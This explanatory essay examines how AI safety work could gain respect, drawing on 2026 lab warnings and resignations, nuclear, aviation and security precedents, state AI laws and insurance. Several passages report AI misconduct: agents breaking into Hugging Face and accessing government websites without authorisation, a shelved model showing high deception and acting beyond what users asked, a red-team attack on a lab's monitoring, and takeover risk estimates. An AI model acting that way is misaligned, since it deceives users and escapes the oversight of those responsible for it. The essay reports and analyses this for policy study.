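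Experts also disagree more about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but more than a third said 10% or more.

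The third difference is that AI has no ready substitute. A refrigerator keeps food just as cold with another coolant, but nobody knows how to build a model that matches the most capable ones and is demonstrably safe. Slowing down would mean giving up income and some of the benefits of AI, at least for a time.

AI does resemble CFCs in one helpful way. Only a few companies make the most advanced products, so experts need to persuade relatively few people. They have already persuaded some of those who run the companies, which took much longer with CFCs.

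### AI warnings since 2023

People have been warning about AI for decades. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Large public statements from people in the industry are more recent. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading companies did so. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google to speak freely about the risks. Later that month he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

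Signing that sentence did not commit anyone to anything. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey in which 59% of Americans agreed with the statement. Among those who disagreed, many thought other threats were more urgent, and about 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence went much further, calling for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. Hinton signed, as did prominent people from the political left and right, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

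In 2026 calls for restraint came increasingly from inside the AI companies. Quartz (2026) reported in June that two senior people at Anthropic had proposed a mechanism for developers and governments to slow down or pause together. In late July, after the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, so his employees risked little by signing. The statement is more useful as evidence that the concern extends across rival companies.

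Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and according to NPR, lawmakers from both parties responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), said Coxon was right and wrote that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

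The timing of the resignation matters more than its reach. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon left after four months and that employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares. Someone who was merely tired of the job, or wanted to become famous as a critic, could have waited two more months and kept some shares. Mills contrasts him with researchers who left Google over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has not given up all his financial interests in the industry. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about how fast the models were improving and what the pressure to race might lead to. His sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that Anthropic engaged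 in misconduct.

Daniel Kokotajlo had already sent an even costlier signal when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away, but his refusal was still informative because he made it when he expected to lose the money.

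Four days after Coxon's resignation, the heads of both companies called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous ones would behave. He had since changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident suggested to him that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

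His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed that the industry should slow down (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

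Paul Christiano gave a more specific warning in November. He helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people have no more power to stop them than a private citizen has to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from thieves, which might take six to twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking for himself and admitted that few people share this view.

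On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people, all unnamed. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People who leak to journalists may risk their jobs, but readers don't know who these sources are or what other motives they might have had. The number of sources and their access make the report worth taking seriously, though it gives outsiders less to check than Coxon's resignation does.

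### Experiments on experts and messengers

Few experiments have tested who can best deliver a warning about AI, and no published experiment seems to have compared warnings that require a sacrifice from the speaker with warnings that don't. The best evidence on whether such sacrifices persuade people comes from solar power. In *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018), Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied a campaign to promote solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteers who had themselves installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than volunteers who had not. The researchers did not assign the panels at random, so the volunteers who installed them may simply have been keener. But in the team's online experiments, people also found an advocate more persuasive when told that the advocate had installed panels,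 because they inferred that the advocate really believed in the panels.

The best evidence on messages about expert agreement comes from research on climate change. Bojana Večkalov and colleagues ran *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) with 10,527 people. Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, while a control group read about something unrelated. The message made people's estimates of scientific agreement more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations. It strengthened their own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly increase their support for public action. If answers follow a bell curve, about 68% of those who read the message had a more accurate idea of the agreement than the average person in the control group, but only 52% to 54%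 held stronger beliefs about climate change. Both figures would be 50% if the message had no effect.

Messages of this kind can work better when the decision is personal and the experts are people's own doctors. In *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues found that 90% of Czech doctors trusted the vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. They gave the true figure to a randomly chosen group within a sample of 2,101 people. Vaccination in that group was about four percentage points higher than in the rest of the sample, and the difference lasted for months.

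Both messages reported agreement of 90% or more. AI experts are far from that level of agreement on extinction, and an honest message would have to give figures like the median of 5%, which could backfire. In the American survey experiment *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest disagreement among scientists reduced support. Safety advocates would do better to report agreement where it exists, for example on the need for researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

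The experiments on AI are less direct. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* describes two in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for AI research, but only indirectly, by changing how much agreement people perceived. Those messages were about AI's benefits, and warnings might work differently. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains the raw answers from an experiment closer to the question. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each read a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed at random to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. The experiment measured credibility, trust and fear, so it cannot show which source would most increase support for safety budgets or testing laws.

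Experts themselves seem hard to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree* also randomly assigned its participants warnings by different authors, with little effect. But the sample was only 111 people. Even if they had been split into just two groups, the survey could have reliably detected only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, which is large for a short text.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a similar contrast between experts and newcomers. It surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody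 raised theirs. The respondents had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the figures cannot be applied to the public. They do give some reason to doubt that experts can easily persuade other experts, which is the first step in this view of how opinion changes.

The speaker may matter most when a subject has become partisan. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018), Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs gave Americans the same kind of correction from different speakers. Republicans who endorsed climate science were the most persuasive, presumably because they spoke against their party's usual position. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", so a Republican who warns about AI now takes a political risk that a Democrat does not.

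### What company leaders gain from warnings

A company that calls its own model dangerous is also advertising it. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) notes that the two chief executives spoke shortly before congressional elections, while both companies were preparing to go public. Experts and former officials interviewed for the article thought the companies were also trying to set the terms of their own oversight. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, accused Amodei of arguing for concentrating economic power in Anthropic.

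This objection is fair for most of what the chief executives said. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, Anthropic would lose little by supporting it, and even a chief executive who privately thought the risk was tiny might do the same. A company in the lead may even welcome limits on how fast others can catch up. Amodei may be sincere, but because his company could benefit, his words alone should hardly change an outsider's mind about whether he is.

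The objection is weaker for warnings that make a company look incompetent. "Our model is immensely powerful" is a good advertisement, but Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is not, since customers and regulators want to hear that a company can control what it sells. The various signals can be compared by what they cost and how else one might explain them:

| Signal | What it cost | What else might explain it |
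|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation | A salary, and shares he would have owned in two months | A wish for fame or a new career in campaigning |
| Hubinger's admission | Embarrassment for his employer | A company culture that rewards candour |
| Signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" | Very little | A wish to look responsible or to agree with the boss |
| Access for outside evaluators | Some secrecy, and some control over bad news | Good publicity, and pressure on rivals to do the same |
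| Calls for an industry-wide slowdown | Nothing until others agree | Favourable rules, or attention before a share sale |

The objection is weakest against Coxon's resignation. He had just given up his shares in Anthropic, so he had no reason to inflate its value, and he did not need to leave two months early to become famous. The objection also does little to weaken Hubinger's statement. Access for evaluators will become a stronger signal if they publish something damaging and the company lets them stay.

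Actual pauses are more persuasive than calls for other people to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to stop training its models for a time. OpenAI lost time in a close race, though it may have had no sensible alternative after losing control of its agents. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI also decided to delay selling shares to the public. The delay might reflect concern about safety, but investors were nervous at the time, and that alone would be a good reason to wait.

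The same test applies to people who dismiss the warnings. ABC News quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, on what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Investors in AI have an obvious interest in avoiding regulation, and they risk no more by dismissing the warnings than employees do by signing them. Some critics have a stronger claim to independence. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. She may be right even if every warning is sincere.

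Sincerity cannot settle which experts are right, and a quiet year would not settle it either. If a sceptic puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at 1% and Christiano puts it at 10%, a year without one moves the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of only

0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1.

Predictions about earlier steps would separate them faster. Christiano also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, unless the industry slows down, there may be a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If a sceptic puts the chance at 2%, a year without superintelligence or a slowdown would shift the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of 0.98 ÷ 0.67, or about 1.5, while the arrival of superintelligence would shift them towards Christiano by a factor of nearly 17. Experts who want outsiders to trust them could publish many forecasts about things that will happen soon if they are right, such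 as how often AI agents will escape from tests. Outsiders could then judge them by their record as well as by what they have given up.

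## The view that laws and professions create respect

Investors rely on auditors even though few can check a company's accounts themselves and most have never met an auditor. They do so partly because American law since the 1930s has required independent accountants to check the books of companies that sell shares to the public. This reliance developed without anyone first having to persuade the public to admire accountants.

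Some people expect AI safety work to gain respect in the same way, once companies need a specialist's approval to sell or insure their products. A few hundred legislators, insurers and chief executives would still have to change their minds, because someone has to pass the law or found the professional body. But the wider public would not have to care much about AI, and most voters already tell pollsters that they favour testing.

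Nuclear power, aviation and computer security are good cases for testing this view. All three changed after accidents or attacks, so people who think disasters change minds can also cite them as evidence. They are more useful for finding out what made the change last and whom the safety staff had to persuade.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators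 at Three Mile Island.

A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", in addition to obeying strict government rules. In December 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, part of the official inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, describes how INPO then supervised 66 sites belonging to 26 companies:

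1. A team of about 20 people inspects each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that inspection only.
2. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site and takes another week or two to write its report. It watches operators deal with simulated emergencies and does not use a checklist.
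3. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5, which means problems serious enough for a shutdown.
4. Once a year INPO's president takes the 26 chief executives into a private room and reveals every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot.
5. The industry's mutual insurer looks at the grades and charges the best plants lower premiums. A company that left INPO would probably lose its cover.

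At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the plants with the top grade. A former head of nuclear operations at a large utility compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

The companies accepted all this because they feared each other's accidents. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over a hundred interviews to describe an industry whose members believed that a disaster at the worst plant could ruin them all. Some invented figures show why such a belief makes a joint inspectorate worth paying for. Suppose an accident anywhere would cost each of the other 25 companies $2 billion in shutdowns and new rules, and a badly run plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of one each year. Help that halves the risk is worth

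0.0005 × $2 billion = $1 million

a year to each of the others, and $25 million to all of them together. One company might not think it worth $1 million to reform someone else's plant, but a club that splits the bill would. INPO's actual budget in 2010 was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

INPO did not have much power at first. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The company did not do enough about them, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission eventually ordered a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel that INPO had convened condemned the plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the inspectors began reporting problems, and from then on the industry took INPO seriously.

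INPO's inspectors gained standing because their grades affected a chief executive's reputation, insurance bill and possibly job. INPO also matched industry salaries, so engineers could join without a pay cut, and employees on loan from other companies went back knowing how other plants worked. Public esteem contributed little, since INPO kept the grades secret.

It is harder to establish whether the inspections made reactors safer. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 91% in 2010, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The Oil Spill Commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. But the regulator also became stricter after 1979, and companies had a financial reason to keep their reactors running. Some of the praise also comes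 from interested witnesses. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO's president and its chairman emeritus testified to the commission.

Critics have been much less impressed. In the 1990s the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* scored plants' responses to 200 reported incidents and gave high marks to only 15, though it conceded that good or routine performance often goes unreported. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had still not made, some of them for problems the regulator had listed as "resolved" as early as 1978. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through more than six inches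 of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had been developing for years, despite inspections by both INPO and the regulator.

INPO clearly raised the standing of safety staff and probably made plants safer, but even a respected inspectorate could miss a serious fault for years.

### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

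The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to use it because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead. Its analysts, many of them retired pilots and air traffic controllers, remove the details that could identify anyone, return the part of the form that names the sender, and pass on the lessons. If the FAA learns of a mistake in some other way, it normally doesn't penalise a pilot who made it unintentionally, reported it to NASA within ten days and has had no other recent violation. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

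Reporting became respected because it became useful to pilots. A pilot who admitted a mistake protected their licence and might see an alert go out to other crews. In time, filing a report became normal professional conduct. The scheme needed pilots' trust and the FAA's consent, but most passengers have never heard of it.

NASA has received well over a million reports, but a count of near misses cannot show whether flying has become safer.

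### Computer security after the worms of 2001

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, infected about 359,000 computers in less than fourteen hours. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, for which the company had released a fix a month earlier. After another worm, Nimda, spread in September, the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to start looking for alternatives to Microsoft's web server.

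In January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all Microsoft employees that when they faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 employees took security training and searched the code for flaws, at an estimated cost of about $100 million. From 2004 it also required most of its products to pass a final security review before release.

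Steve Lipner, who helped run the programme, reported in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2004) that Microsoft issued 24 serious security bulletins in the first year of Windows Server 2003, compared with 62 in the first year of Windows 2000. That fall is too large to dismiss, although bulletins cover only the flaws that somebody has found, and two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, did great damage in 2003.

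Security staff at Microsoft gained standing when large customers threatened to leave and the company let a security review delay a product. Laws later extended the change to companies that had not been alarmed by computer worms. From 2003 California required organisations to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data, which gave executives a reason to prevent thefts they might once have kept quiet. In 2017 New York's Department of Financial Services began requiring banks and insurers to appoint a chief information security officer who reports to the board.

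Information security work later came to pay well. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 183,000 information security analysts in 2024. Their median salary was $124,910, nearly as much as the $133,080 median for software developers.

### What the AI laws require

Three US states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law requires developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, but Illinois also requires an audit.

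| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Published framework and reports on new models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Both of the other states considered audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual audit in the December 2025 version of the act. The final version of March 2026 does not include it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow. The drafters evidently expected the law to create a profession, as the view predicts,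 but the final version of SB 53 left audits out.

According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors in Illinois will check each year whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each failure and recommend improvements. They must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send the report to the state. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that auditors must be free from specified conflicts of interest.

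This gives safety work a limited legal role. The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law and followed its own procedures. A company with a weak framework could in principle comply with it perfectly. The auditor also cannot stop a release, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

The audits alone will not employ many people. Suppose ten companies qualify and each audit takes as much work as an INPO inspection, with twenty people for six weeks. That makes

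10 × 20 × 6 = 1,200 person-weeks a year,

or full-time work for about 26 people. Even audits five times as large would employ only about 130. If the law creates many jobs, most will be inside the companies, for people who run the tests and keep the records that auditors want to see.

Reporting under the Illinois law also differs from the aviation scheme. Companies must report incidents to the state's attorney general, the only official who can sue them under the law. That is reasonable for serious incidents, since the FAA does not protect pilots after accidents either. But a company has little reason to volunteer a near miss to an official who might take it to court. A neutral body like NASA could collect those reports. For employees, the law requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and forbids retaliation. That addresses a real problem. In a survey of offshore drilling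 crews a few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, 46% of respondents on that rig felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

The European Union has given its regulator much more power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which includes giving the people responsible for managing serious risks enough staff, money and computing power. This comes close to giving chief executives a legal reason to fund a safety team.

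### Insurance

Insurers could in theory reward AI safety work without any new regulation. Nuclear insurers can reward safety work because INPO gives them a grade for each plant, and because most of the losses they cover, such as damage to the reactor, have a known scale. AI insurers have no such grades and few past losses to learn from. Some would rather avoid the risk, and in January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI.

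Insurance also works badly for the largest disasters, because an insurer's payout has a limit. If p is the yearly chance of an accident, L the damage and C the most the insurer will pay, the expected payout is

p × (the smaller of L and C).

If an accident would cost $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, safety work that halves the chance is worth $500 million a year to society. But if the company's insurance policy pays at most $1 billion, the same work lowers the expected payout by only $500,000 a year, so the premium would hardly change. Insurers are therefore much more likely to raise the standing of staff who prevent fraud, data leaks and faulty advice than of researchers who work on loss of control.

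A law could force companies to carry more insurance, but small firms would object. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, Congress considered raising the $75 million cap on an oil company's liability for damages other than clean-up costs. The effort stalled over fears that smaller drillers could not afford the premiums. This objection is weaker for frontier models because the leading AI companies are large.

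### Money, jobs and pay

Government institutes give AI safety workers secure jobs and official status. In 2023, Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute with £100 million, while Congress gave the American equivalent $10 million for 2024. But no British law requires companies to let the institute test their models. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release. That would help, though a company might also propose it to get testing on terms it can accept.

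AI safety is still a small field. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. The count depends heavily on which work is included, and the field has probably grown since. Even so, INPO alone had about 400 employees in 2010 for an industry of 104 reactors.

Pay depends on the employer. In late 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would manage its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. Researchers at the British institute could expect between £65,000 and £145,000. INPO avoided this gap by matching industry salaries, which it could afford because the companies funded it. Illinois allows its emergency management agency to charge large developers for the cost of running the law, so the agency could in principle use that money to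 pay competitive salaries without letting the companies choose its staff.

Reliable figures on what AI companies spend on safety are scarce, partly because people disagree about which work counts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds a computing overhead of about 20%. If that applies to all the work it covers, a job that used 100 chips now needs 120. This is a substantial addition for a company short of computing power. Earlier, in 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received it. The monitoring is more likely to last, because engineers build it into everyday work and would have to switch it off to save money.

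### A release that safety tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, writes that it was likely to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, it had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them first. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised.

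Here safety staff influenced a decision about an important product, which is the hardest of the five signs to fake. OpenAI apparently had not planned to publicize the decision, since it confirmed the news only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. But the delay was short, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

The faults were also bad for business, because customers do not want a model that lies to them or uses their accounts without permission. A product manager with no interest in preventing catastrophes might have made the same decision. The staff's power would be clearer if they had stopped a model that customers liked but that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon.

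Laws probably played only a small part. Lehane (2026) explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had introduced a compulsory alignment test before wider internal use of a model, along with more monitoring, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Astra had approached the company's most serious level of cyber ability. A week before the shelving, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models because agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. This sequence fits the view that incidents change minds at least as well as the view that laws do.

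OpenAI's safety staff also depend on company leaders for their power. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them under the oversight of a board committee. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Nuclear companies had less reason to want such a clause, because most sold electricity in separate areas and lost few customers to each other. An AI company can lose business within weeks if it holds back a model, and it might gain customers after a rival's accident. The fear that made INPO possible is therefore weaker in AI, unless companies expect one accident to bring strict rules for all of them.

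### When compliance grows and safety does not

A company can hire hundreds of people to write safety documents and be no safer. BP, for example, reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. Those figures may well have been accurate, but they did not measure the risk of major accidents. Investigators of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls, rather than the control of major hazards. Five years later, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling for BP.

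Safety documents can fail in the same way. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. It had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The engineers who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats such cases as a goal for the company's own training runs. It says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, though the Nimrod review suggests that even in aviation their rigour varies.

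Voluntary industry schemes are especially open to this objection. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a programme that the chemical industry adopted after the leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. They found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. The Oil Spill Commission describes the programme more favourably, because executives put pressure on members that broke its code. But this pressure is less convincing when nobody outside the company checks the results, as was the case at the time of the study.

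Others object that safety bodies do too much. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calls INPO "bloated" and "paperwork obsessed", and complains that it ignores the cost of its demands and the harm from other sources of electricity. This is a fair warning about any body whose only task is to prevent one type of accident. But it does not explain why American reactors produced so much more electricity after INPO was created, though they might have improved even faster with less paperwork.

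AI laws have led companies to publish new documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet Californian and European rules. An older framework, still in use, covers practices that go beyond the law. A new document about existing practices does not by itself make anyone safer, but it gives auditors and employees something to hold the company to, and California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework.

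Auditors can find out whether safety has improved by looking for faults themselves. Suppose two teams search a company's monitoring system separately. One finds 30 weaknesses, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. If the teams work independently and every weakness is equally easy to find, the likely total is

30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50.

Together the teams found 38 weaknesses, so about 12 remain. If the company fixes the 38 and the estimate is lower the next year, its safety work has probably achieved something, however much paperwork it produces. Some weaknesses are harder to find than others, so the true total is usually higher than the estimate. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring was a search of this kind by one person. A second independent search would have made it possible to estimate how many weaknesses the first one missed.

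The Illinois law allows such searches but does not clearly require them. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. Somebody will have to write them before January 2028. OpenAI wants to develop industry standards with its competitors, and it has endorsed a California bill, AB 1405, that would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence. Companies know their own systems best, but audits would also cost them least if auditors only read documents.

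## The view that AI safety work does not deserve higher standing

People who oppose giving AI safety work more money and authority include socialists, venture capitalists, computer scientists and campaigners who want AI development to stop. They disagree with one another at least as much as they disagree with safety researchers. Some think the work is useless or harmful. Others want more of it, but done by different people or focused on different dangers.

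### Warnings that help the companies

An AI company that helps write the standards for its own auditors has an obvious interest in the outcome. Critics see the same interest behind the companies' public warnings, which advertise a powerful product and give the companies a say in the rules. ABC News reports that even Jacob Coxon's resignation became useful to the industry. Coxon had called for a pause, but the companies used his post to promote their own safety efforts and present themselves as cautious market leaders, just when they needed to raise money from investors.

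Strict rules can also protect big companies from small ones. A $5 million annual audit would take 1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million, but only 0.025% of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion. The American state laws limit this problem by applying their main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, but requiring a licence for every capable model could keep newcomers out altogether. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants the government to regulate AI but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

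Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites Katja Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Some people who are not worried also have a financial interest in AI. Yann LeCun, for example, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton, runs a $3 billion AI company.

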